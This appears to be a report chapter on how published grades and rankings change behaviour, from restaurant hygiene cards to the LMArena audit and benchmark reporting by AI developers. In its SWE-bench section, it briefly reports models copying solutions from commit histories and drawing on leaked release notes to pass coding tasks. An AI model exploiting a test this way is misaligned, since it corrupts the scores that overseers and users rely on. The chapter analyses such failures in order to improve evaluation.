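Los Angeles County allows a rare comparison between organisations that had to show their grades and those that could hide them. In 1998 the county began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene inspections, printed on cards for their windows. Each city in the county decided whether to make posting compulsory. Where it was not, inspectors still issued a card, but the restaurant could choose not to display it.

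*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, examines the change. Inspection scores rose by broadly similar amounts under both arrangements. Restaurants' revenue also became more sensitive to their hygiene, so customers seem to have noticed the cards.

The results from the voluntary cities fit the unraveling argument unusually well. Every restaurant had a grade, posting it cost nothing, and customers at the door could see when the card was missing. These conditions hold less clearly for a blank entry on an AI safety benchmark. Restaurants in the voluntary cities may also have expected their city to make posting compulsory soon, which would have given them a reason to clean up regardless of how customers interpreted a missing card.

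Cities adopted the rule at different times, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the cards from countywide changes. It doesn't show that kitchens became cleaner, because inspectors might have become more generous once a point or two could decide whether a restaurant kept its A. Scores did bunch at 90, the lowest score that earned an A, after the cards were introduced.

Jin and Leslie therefore looked for an effect on health by comparing hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California. They estimated that the cards had reduced Los Angeles admissions by about 20%. For years this was among the best-known evidence that publishing grades works.

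In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) challenged the claim that restaurant grade cards in Los Angeles had reduced illness. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began, so hospital admissions in Los Angeles were bound to fall afterwards. The rest of the state was a poor comparison because the outbreak had affected the south most. When they applied the same method to other southern counties, they found the same apparent benefit, although none of those counties had changed its grading. Inspection scores did rise, but the admissions data no longer support the claim that the cards reduced illness.

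### Which firms respond to a bad rating

Restaurants depend on passing customers, but large industrial firms may care more about investors. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel's *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010) examined several hundred American firms. The ratings came from KLD, an agency that judged companies' environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid polluters. Firms couldn't escape a rating by refusing to take part.

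Firms with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than firms with better ratings or none. The response was stronger among firms that had cheap ways to improve or more to gain from improving, such as those in heavily regulated industries. For an AI scorecard, this suggests that low grades will prompt the most change where the remedy is cheap, such as publishing a policy the company already has, and may prompt much less where it is expensive, such as delaying a release.

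Chatterji and Toffel used KLD's decision to rate many more companies. KLD had not waited for particular firms to start improving before it rated them, so the timing of the ratings is less likely to explain the result. Comparison with unrated firms also helps to rule out a general fall in emissions. But the firms that KLD rated badly had bad records, which could have attracted regulators and campaigners at the same time. Some of these firms may also have had an unusually dirty year and then returned to normal.

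The study measured improvement using the emissions that factories must report to the US government, which is more convincing evidence than a better rating would have been. But firms estimate many of these figures themselves, and a company can lower its total by moving polluting work to a supplier. The study supports the claim that bad ratings prompted firms to act, but how much pollution this prevented is less certain.

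### Better scores and worse outcomes

Hospitals can also improve a grade in a more troubling way, by changing whom they treat. Around 1990, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. Turning away the 20 sicker patients lowers it to 1% without making the surgeon more skilled, and those patients may be worse off.

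The states adjusted the published death rates for patients' recorded illnesses to discourage surgeons from turning away high-risk patients. But a surgeon can often see signs of danger that the records leave out, and a hospital can make its patients look sicker on paper by recording more of their conditions. New York's adjusted death rate fell sharply after publication began, but that figure alone couldn't show whether surgery had improved, surgeons had avoided risky patients, or hospitals had recorded more conditions.

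In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite avoided the problem by studying elderly heart-attack patients in general, including those who never had surgery, so a hospital couldn't improve the result by refusing to operate. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that published no such reports.

The reports led hospitals and surgeons to favour healthier patients for surgery. They also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. Overall, though, spending rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the reports had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

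The comparison with other states makes it unlikely that a national change in heart treatment caused this. It doesn't rule out something else that happened in New York and Pennsylvania in the same years, and two states are a small sample. The study also covers only the early years of the reports, when hospitals and regulators had had little time to adapt. It is still the clearest warning among these studies, because the published measure and patients' health moved in opposite directions, which is the danger the multitask model describes. The hospitals could not avoid this danger by withdrawing, because the states required them to report.

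Governments have responded to rankings in similar ways. From the mid-2000s, the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, using measures such as the number of days needed to register one. In *The Power of Ranking*, Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons (2019) found that governments changed their regulations in response to the ranking and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to climb it. Governments may have cared about the ranking because it could influence investors' views, and an experiment with American portfolio managers tested whether it did. India's campaign to rise in the ranking involved several ministries over several years.

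A comparison group is harder to find for this study, because the Bank ranked nearly every country. Comparing a government's reforms before and after the ranking began can show a change in timing, but many governments were cutting business regulation in those years anyway. Accounts of officials working directly on their country's rank make the Bank's influence more believable, but they can't be used to estimate how much reform would have happened without the ranking.

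A higher rank also didn't always mean that business had become easier. In India, the Bank measured conditions only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms elsewhere didn't count. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa (2018) calculated that changes in the Bank's method explained most of one celebrated rise in India's rank. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) compared the times set out in *Doing Business* with those that firms in developing countries reported, and found that the two were often barely related, so a government could shorten the official procedure without changing what firms experienced.

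The countries ranked in the World Bank's *Doing Business* report were also members of the Bank, and some had considerable influence over it. In August 2020 the Bank suspended publication after staff reported irregularities in the data. Its review found improper changes affecting China in the 2018 edition and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. Without the changes, China would have ranked 85th instead of 78th. An outside law firm later reported that senior Bank officials had pressured staff over China's result while the Bank was seeking more capital from its members. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, denied wrongdoing. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

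## Experiments and audits on the Arena chatbot leaderboard

Arena, the voting leaderboard for AI models, earns money from companies whose models it ranks. The World Bank had a similar difficulty when it ranked its own member countries. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena. In 2025, researchers audited it and found that some developers had privately tested many models before releasing one publicly.

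### How votes become ratings

Visitors to Arena vote between two unnamed models or declare a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating strength from paired contests. Each AI model has a positive number for its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then:

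P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A model of strength 3 should beat one of strength 2 in 60% of their contests. Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, so the result takes account of how strong each opponent was. It then converts the strengths into ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

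A model rated 1,300 has about a 57% chance of beating one rated 1,250, because the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. A 20-point lead gives only about a 53% chance, so a visitor would often struggle to tell neighbouring models on the list apart.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. But it assumes the mix of questions stays about the same and that nobody picks which results count. The audit raised doubts about both assumptions.

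### Counting the private models

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, combines records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the records came from Arena's published data, which leave out contests involving unreleased models. To find these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company.

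The researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta's were all tested in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Another 16 from Meta appeared on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found none from university laboratories. These counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about who made it. March was an unusual month for Meta, and other companies may test just as heavily before their own launches.

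Several of the researchers, including Singh, worked for Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models Arena ranks. The study grew out of Cohere's experience with the leaderboard. Its team thought Arena was showing one of Cohere's models, Aya Expanse, to too few visitors. When the team asked about this in November 2024, it learned that some companies were privately testing several variants at once. According to The Logic, Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst had also criticised Arena before the paper came out, saying that the test doesn't show whether a model suits business customers.

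Cohere therefore had an interest in discrediting the leaderboard. The paper discloses the connection, and some of its authors worked at universities and at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Outsiders can check the findings based on Arena's published data, but they have to rely more on trust for the team's count of private models.

### Why the best of many variants looks too good

A developer that tests many variants can see each one's rating before deciding which to release. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will, on average, be about 20 points too high. The expected excess is about 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten, and 22 with 50. A leaderboard designed like Blum and Hardt's Ladder would hide gains this small, but Arena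 gives the developer each variant's rating.

An error of 10 points in an Arena rating is realistic. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about ±20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10.

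In its reply to the paper, Arena noted that the two margins of error overlapped and said the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is right, since two ratings with this much error will differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the objection doesn't address the researchers' point, because a developer that can choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

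The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger Aya Vision model. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring one. If a developer releases that version, its higher rating is partly deserved. Arena made this argument in its reply, saying a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

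The paper's largest estimates combine luck with real differences between variants. They come from a simulation in which the researchers drew variants from a range of abilities centred on a rating of 1,200. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20. The two figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of abilities arbitrarily, so the size of the gain was not evidence about its leaderboard. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That is half the excess in the example above, mainly because Arena assumed a smaller error in each rating.

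Votes cast after release correct the part of the score that came from luck, because new voters are as likely to underrate the chosen variant as to overrate it. If Arena combines old and new votes, an expected excess of 20 points falls to about 10 once the two are equal in number, and to about 2 once there are nine times as many new votes. If Arena discards the old votes, the bias disappears immediately, though the new rating will be noisy at first. Arena is therefore right that the bias fades, but the developer may already have announced its launch-day rank by then.

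### Was private testing open to everyone?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked if Arena had the capacity. It said large companies submitted more because they built more models. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

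The researchers count only four private Cohere models on the main leaderboard, all submitted for their study, and say that Cohere had never tested privately before. Arena's total differs from theirs partly because it includes image models. Readers cannot tell from either total whether Arena ever turned a developer away.

Arena promised that a future version of its policy would state explicitly that every developer could test several variants. The earlier version was therefore probably unclear on this point, and a small laboratory that didn't know about the option couldn't use it. Not knowing about the option, favouritism, or a lack of models to test would each explain the absence of university models equally well.

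Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed by Arena's first response for another reason. Arena had stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison objected that this didn't address companies testing dozens of variants and quietly withdrawing the weaker ones. He also argued that readers lose useful information because they can't see how often a developer's attempts fail.

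### Who receives the voters' questions

Private testing also gives developers data. Each contest on Arena sends a real person's request to two models, and a developer that hosts its own model receives every request sent to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving that model. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

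Singh and colleagues used each developer's share of contests to estimate its share of the data. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. All models with private weights together received 61.4%, while 83 models with public weights received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Arena complained that the researchers had undercounted open models, which it put at 40.9% of the total. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so much of this dispute is about definitions. The figures don't show how much data any company used for training.

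The shares depend partly on how often Arena shows each model. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests in a day, while the daily maximum for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to improve visitors' experience. This is a reasonable way to run a website, but it gives the leading companies more data to help them stay ahead.

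To test how useful the data is, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model. All three had the same number of training steps, but Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of their respective training examples. The models then answered 500 questions from Arena-Hard, a fixed test drawn from Arena users' requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

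| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on the general exam fell slightly. The extra training seems to have taught the models to answer Arena's kind of question without making them more knowledgeable. Repetition in Arena's questions may have helped, since 7.3% of the requests Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

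Arena objected that this experiment involved no human voters, so it couldn't support a claim about gains on the live leaderboard. The finding is still relevant to the live leaderboard, because Arena-Hard's rankings agree closely with those from human votes, and a developer could reasonably expect training on Arena data to help with both. It is unknown how many rating points the developer would gain on the live leaderboard.

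### Models that quietly disappear

Arena's public code listed 47 of the 243 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests. These included about 88% of models with public weights, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of models with private weights. The difference isn't strong evidence of bias, because the researchers didn't compare models of the same age and quality. Arena's failure to give notice is easier to criticise, because a developer might not know that Arena had stopped updating its model's score.

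Old scores can also mislead readers if the mix of requests changes. Russian-language requests, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would have received few Russian requests, so its score would barely reflect that skill.

The researchers simulated removals with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D was removed before the second task became common, the final ranking differed from the one produced when all four models stayed. Removing too many models can also break the chains of shared opponents that Bradley-Terry ratings need. Arena says it adjusts for differences in how often models appear, but this can't replace the results of contests that never took place. The simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking,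 but it doesn't measure how inaccurate Arena's ranking was.

Dishonest votes are another possible source of error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites studies in which people could identify models from their anonymous replies and change the rankings with targeted votes at low cost. The paper didn't look for such votes on Arena, which uses bot detection, vote limits and other safeguards. A developer's fans or competitors could try to cast such votes without the developer's knowledge, so staying out of private testing wouldn't protect the developer.

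### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which appeared near the top of Arena. The ranked model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a different version from the one whose weights Meta had made public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a custom model optimised for human preference. Arena also said that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what Arena expected from developers.

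Arena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental model so that people could judge the replies for themselves. It also added the public version to the leaderboard, where that version ranked far lower. Arena said it was updating its rules to prevent further confusion. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, later linked the episode to the 27 private tests. Neither source shows that Meta chose the experimental model because it had won those tests.

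This ranking was misleading because voters had rated an experimental model, and anyone who downloaded Maverick got a different one. New votes wouldn't have corrected it, because voters may have preferred the experimental model, in which case more votes would only have confirmed its high rating.

### What Arena changed

Arena has since adopted some of the audit's recommendations, but not the most important one. The table compares the recommendations with Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

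| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score permanently | Developers receive private scores and may withdraw unreleased models |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several variants, within Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | Arena may retire models for several reasons and sets no quotas |
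| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has tightened its rules on early scores. In its reply, it had promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena (2025) went further that September by marking the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary", regardless of the number of variants. But it replaced the 2,000-vote threshold with "enough" fresh votes, and the mark doesn't show whether the developer tested two variants or 27.

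By April 2026, Arena had also written a rule that would cover much of the Maverick problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets a developer publish a score shortly before a model's general release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also release the model within two weeks of the score and give Arena access for at least 30 days.

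Arena's policy on data access has become less specific. In an earlier version, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised that from July 2025 it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names. In the September 2025 and later versions, it promises only a fraction of the data. Arena also publishes its ranking code, but outsiders can't fully recalculate a ranking without all the votes.

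### Arena's investors and customers

According to The Next Web (2026), Arena became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the following month. It began selling evaluations that September. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It said it sold evaluation services to AI laboratories and other businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. Sales were then running at about $30 million a year.

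By October 2026, Arena's annual revenue had passed $100 million. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports a new valuation of $3.1 billion after a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. Arena also released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. It therefore now judges its customers' models on something close to safety as well as popularity.

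Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Next Web that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as firms that supply human feedback for training models. Arena thus earns money by helping developers improve models that it then ranks. Sacra, an investment research firm, says Arena's growth depends on how actively laboratories test and release models. A strict limit on private variants could therefore annoy Arena's customers and, if it also covered paid testing, reduce Arena's income.

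Arena pledged in 2025 to remain neutral, and none of these sources contains evidence that a paying company has received a better rank than it earned. The conflict of interest is more likely to influence the rules than individual scores. Arena allowed private testing before it had a product to sell, so money doesn't explain why the practice began, but it gives Arena a reason to keep it.

### Entering without the risk of a public failure

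Suppose a developer thinks its new model is equally likely to rank third or thirtieth. If every result were public, a cautious developer might not enter. Private testing lets it see the result first. If the model ranks thirtieth, the developer can withdraw it, improve it or release another variant, and readers never learn about the failure. The failed test also supplies conversations that the developer can use to improve the next version.

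The protection ends when a model is released. Under its policy, Arena can test a public model without the developer's consent, and it won't stop such a test once it begins. A company with nothing better to release may therefore still get a poor public rank, but it will have had a warning and a chance to choose its strongest variant. Companies with many variants benefit most, since a laboratory with only one finished model can learn its likely rank in advance but has no other variant to release.

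Readers can't treat the missing results as bad news, because they don't know which companies have withdrawn a model or how many variants each one tested. This makes unraveling unlikely, because a company that tested one variant can't easily distinguish itself from one that tested 27.

Arena could reduce this problem by stating how many variants each developer had tested, without publishing every failed score. Readers could then treat a narrow lead at launch with more caution. Developers might test less on Arena as a result, and Arena would lose some of their business. But they would still have a strong reason to take part, since a high rank brings publicity and can help a developer qualify for other rankings, such as the Future of Life Institute's scorecard.

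## Capability benchmarks: omitted scores, special test conditions and retired tests

Arena lets a developer see its models' scores before it chooses which one to release. A developer has even more control over a launch announcement, because it decides which benchmarks to report, which harness to use and when a test is no longer worth running.

### What launch announcements leave out

Stanford HAI's comparison of seven leading models covers nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety, fairness and factuality, so each group has 63 possible scores. Developers had reported 36 of the scores in the first group (57%) and five in the second (8%). Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2 and one was for Mistral 3 Large. Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI reported no scores in the second group.

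GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each had reported results on eight of the nine capability tests, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large on three, and Grok 4.1 on none.

The safety count understates how much testing developers publish, because it leaves out any test that isn't among Stanford HAI's nine, one of which dates from 2021. But omitted safety scores may be harder to replace than omitted capability scores. Stanford HAI notes that public evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena mostly test reasoning, coding, maths and image handling. If a company omits a coding score, one of them will probably publish it anyway, but there may be nobody to publish a missing fairness score.

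Lists of benchmarks also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for the company's flagship model, has results for only four of Stanford HAI's nine capability benchmarks. Newer tests have replaced the rest, so a missing score may mean only that the developer considers the test outdated. The post's alignment table is harder for outsiders to use because most of its six tests are internal to OpenAI, Anthropic's models appear in only one row, and Google's model appears in none.

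OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). This omission is more curious than the others because OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) had cited GDPval, the company's own test of professional work, as an example of careful benchmark design. Artificial Analysis had found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test weighted by economic value, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

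A weak GDPval score is therefore plausible, but OpenAI did publish some weak results. Its launch post lists Astra at 61.2 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. It also shows Astra trailing by almost eight points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

### OpenAI's departure from SWE-bench

OpenAI went further with SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped create. In 2024, OpenAI's reviewers checked 1,699 problems from an older test and kept 500. Each problem is a real fault or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads the description and the existing code, then writes a change that must pass tests it can't see.

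On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the test. It had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

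Most often, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One hidden test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would have failed.

The figure of 59.4% covers only the problems that OpenAI audited, which were the ones its model did worst on. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best at the time, which would leave very little room to measure further progress.

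Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one, its written reasoning used knowledge of the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, spend up to 15 turns per task trying to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details from memory. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The post gives examples but not the rate for each model, so it doesn't show which model's scores contamination had raised most.

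OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had launched in September 2025. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes a test with harder tasks and code that models were less likely to have seen. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

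This time an automated filter screened every public task and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Some faults made a task unfairly hard and others let an incomplete solution pass, so high and low scores were both suspect. The best model failed only 19.7% of the tasks, so even on the lower count it must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark.

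### A sound retirement or a convenient one

OpenAI ran both audits itself, with engineers it had recruited. Outsiders have since supported its main conclusion, though none repeated its exact procedure. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that also runs its own tests of models, labels that benchmark "Flawed", citing its own review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the entire SWE-bench Pro set, which found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's, but it counts only tasks that are unfairly hard.

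Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. It found that some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A successful replication does not rule out such faults. The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4. This confirms that OpenAI reported its scores accurately, but does not show whether the tasks were fair.

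The timing of the first departure did suit OpenAI. The 80.9% score on SWE-bench Verified belonged to a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, according to Clauday's blog post *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was second, about a point behind. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had claimed the best result earlier in February for its new GPT-5.3-Codex.

A company can have a good reason to leave and still choose a convenient moment. A new ranking of the same models without the 82 faulty problems would be useful evidence. If OpenAI's models rose to the top, the faults had kept them out of first place, and the company had both a motive to leave and a fair complaint. If the order stayed the same, the departure hid a small but real deficit. Removing the faulty problems wouldn't correct for contamination, though, so testing the models on new problems written after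 they finished training would be better.

It would also help to know when OpenAI first suspected the faults, because a company that kept advertising a score for months after finding them would look opportunistic. Developers could avoid that suspicion by saying in advance when they would abandon a test, for example once independent reviewers found faults in 10% of its tasks.

On the present evidence, SWE-bench Verified deserved to be retired. The audit counted against OpenAI's own model as well as its competitors', other evaluators reached similar conclusions, and OpenAI later rejected the replacement it had recommended. Self-interest may explain why OpenAI acted in February rather than the previous autumn. Dropping the benchmark gave it little protection, since anyone can still run the test on its models. Epoch AI has a version with 484 of the tasks.

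### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A developer that dislikes its score can also dispute the test conditions. OpenAI did this in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

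ARC Prize originally gave every model the same prompt and allowed no custom harness, because it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of the people who built software around it. An experiment with Duke University supported this rule. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

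OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes the low score to the test harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the game's record once it grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

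OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol was higher than the record of 30.2% held by Claude Opus 5, but the two models had played under different conditions. ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 with the official harness on games that it keeps off the internet, while Sol's score came from the public set. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considered general settings acceptable if they were available to every customer, unlike harnesses made for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if the tester reported the settings and costs clearly.

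When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own memory features, which here were the two settings from July.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
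|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference to scores with the Standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter. Astra, however, did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so chance may explain some of these differences.

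ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness as the score to use for fair comparisons between companies. OpenAI's launch post puts Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, both from the Standard harness, and mentions the difference only in a footnote. The row shows a 92-point gap between Astra and Sol, which shrinks to about 55 points when both models use the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison.

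The 99.9% is a real result, and it may be the better guide for a customer who will use Astra with those settings on. But a reader who wants to know how much Astra improved on Sol needs both models' scores under the same conditions. Sol's score would surely have risen with the Provider Adapter too, since the same settings raised it in July. Other models can also gain a lot from a better harness. TNW reports that Nvidia built one that let Claude Opus 5 clear every level.

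OpenAI got a second official score without leaving the leaderboard. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled, which gives readers more information but also gives each developer two numbers to choose from. ARC Prize takes donations from AI laboratories, and it promises in its testing policy that donors have no influence over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Money may have played no part in its decision to add the second harness, since OpenAI's technical argument was reasonable. However, ARC Prize's practice doesn't always match its policy. As of November 2026 it capped a single run at $10,000, yet the cheapest of its Astra results had cost $17,332.

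A developer that sells access to its model only through its own service might be able to avoid ARC-AGI-3 altogether. ARC Prize requires every company whose service it uses to agree not to retain the test data, and the developer could refuse. If the model's weights are public, though, ARC Prize can run the model through another provider.

Some of OpenAI's other launch figures changed after publication. *Fortune* compared archived copies of the Astra post and found five altered results, according to TNW. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Most of the changes favoured OpenAI, but two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up. OpenAI told *Fortune* that results normally vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the harness and the run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, criticised the practice as "benchmaxxing", meaning that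 a company repeats a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, thought the late changes were ordinary and suggested that companies explain each revision. Doing so would take little effort and would let readers distinguish a corrected mistake from a rerun that happened to score higher.

### FrontierMath and its funder

The dispute over FrontierMath was about who had funded it. Epoch AI launched the benchmark, a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished maths problems, in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

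In January 2025 it emerged that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had given only a verbal promise not to train on them. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and admitted it should have pressed harder for the right to tell its contributors. It published the terms of access and arranged a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

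When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model scored about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But secret questions protect a benchmark only if the companies competing on it can't see them, and OpenAI was both FrontierMath's largest customer and a competitor.

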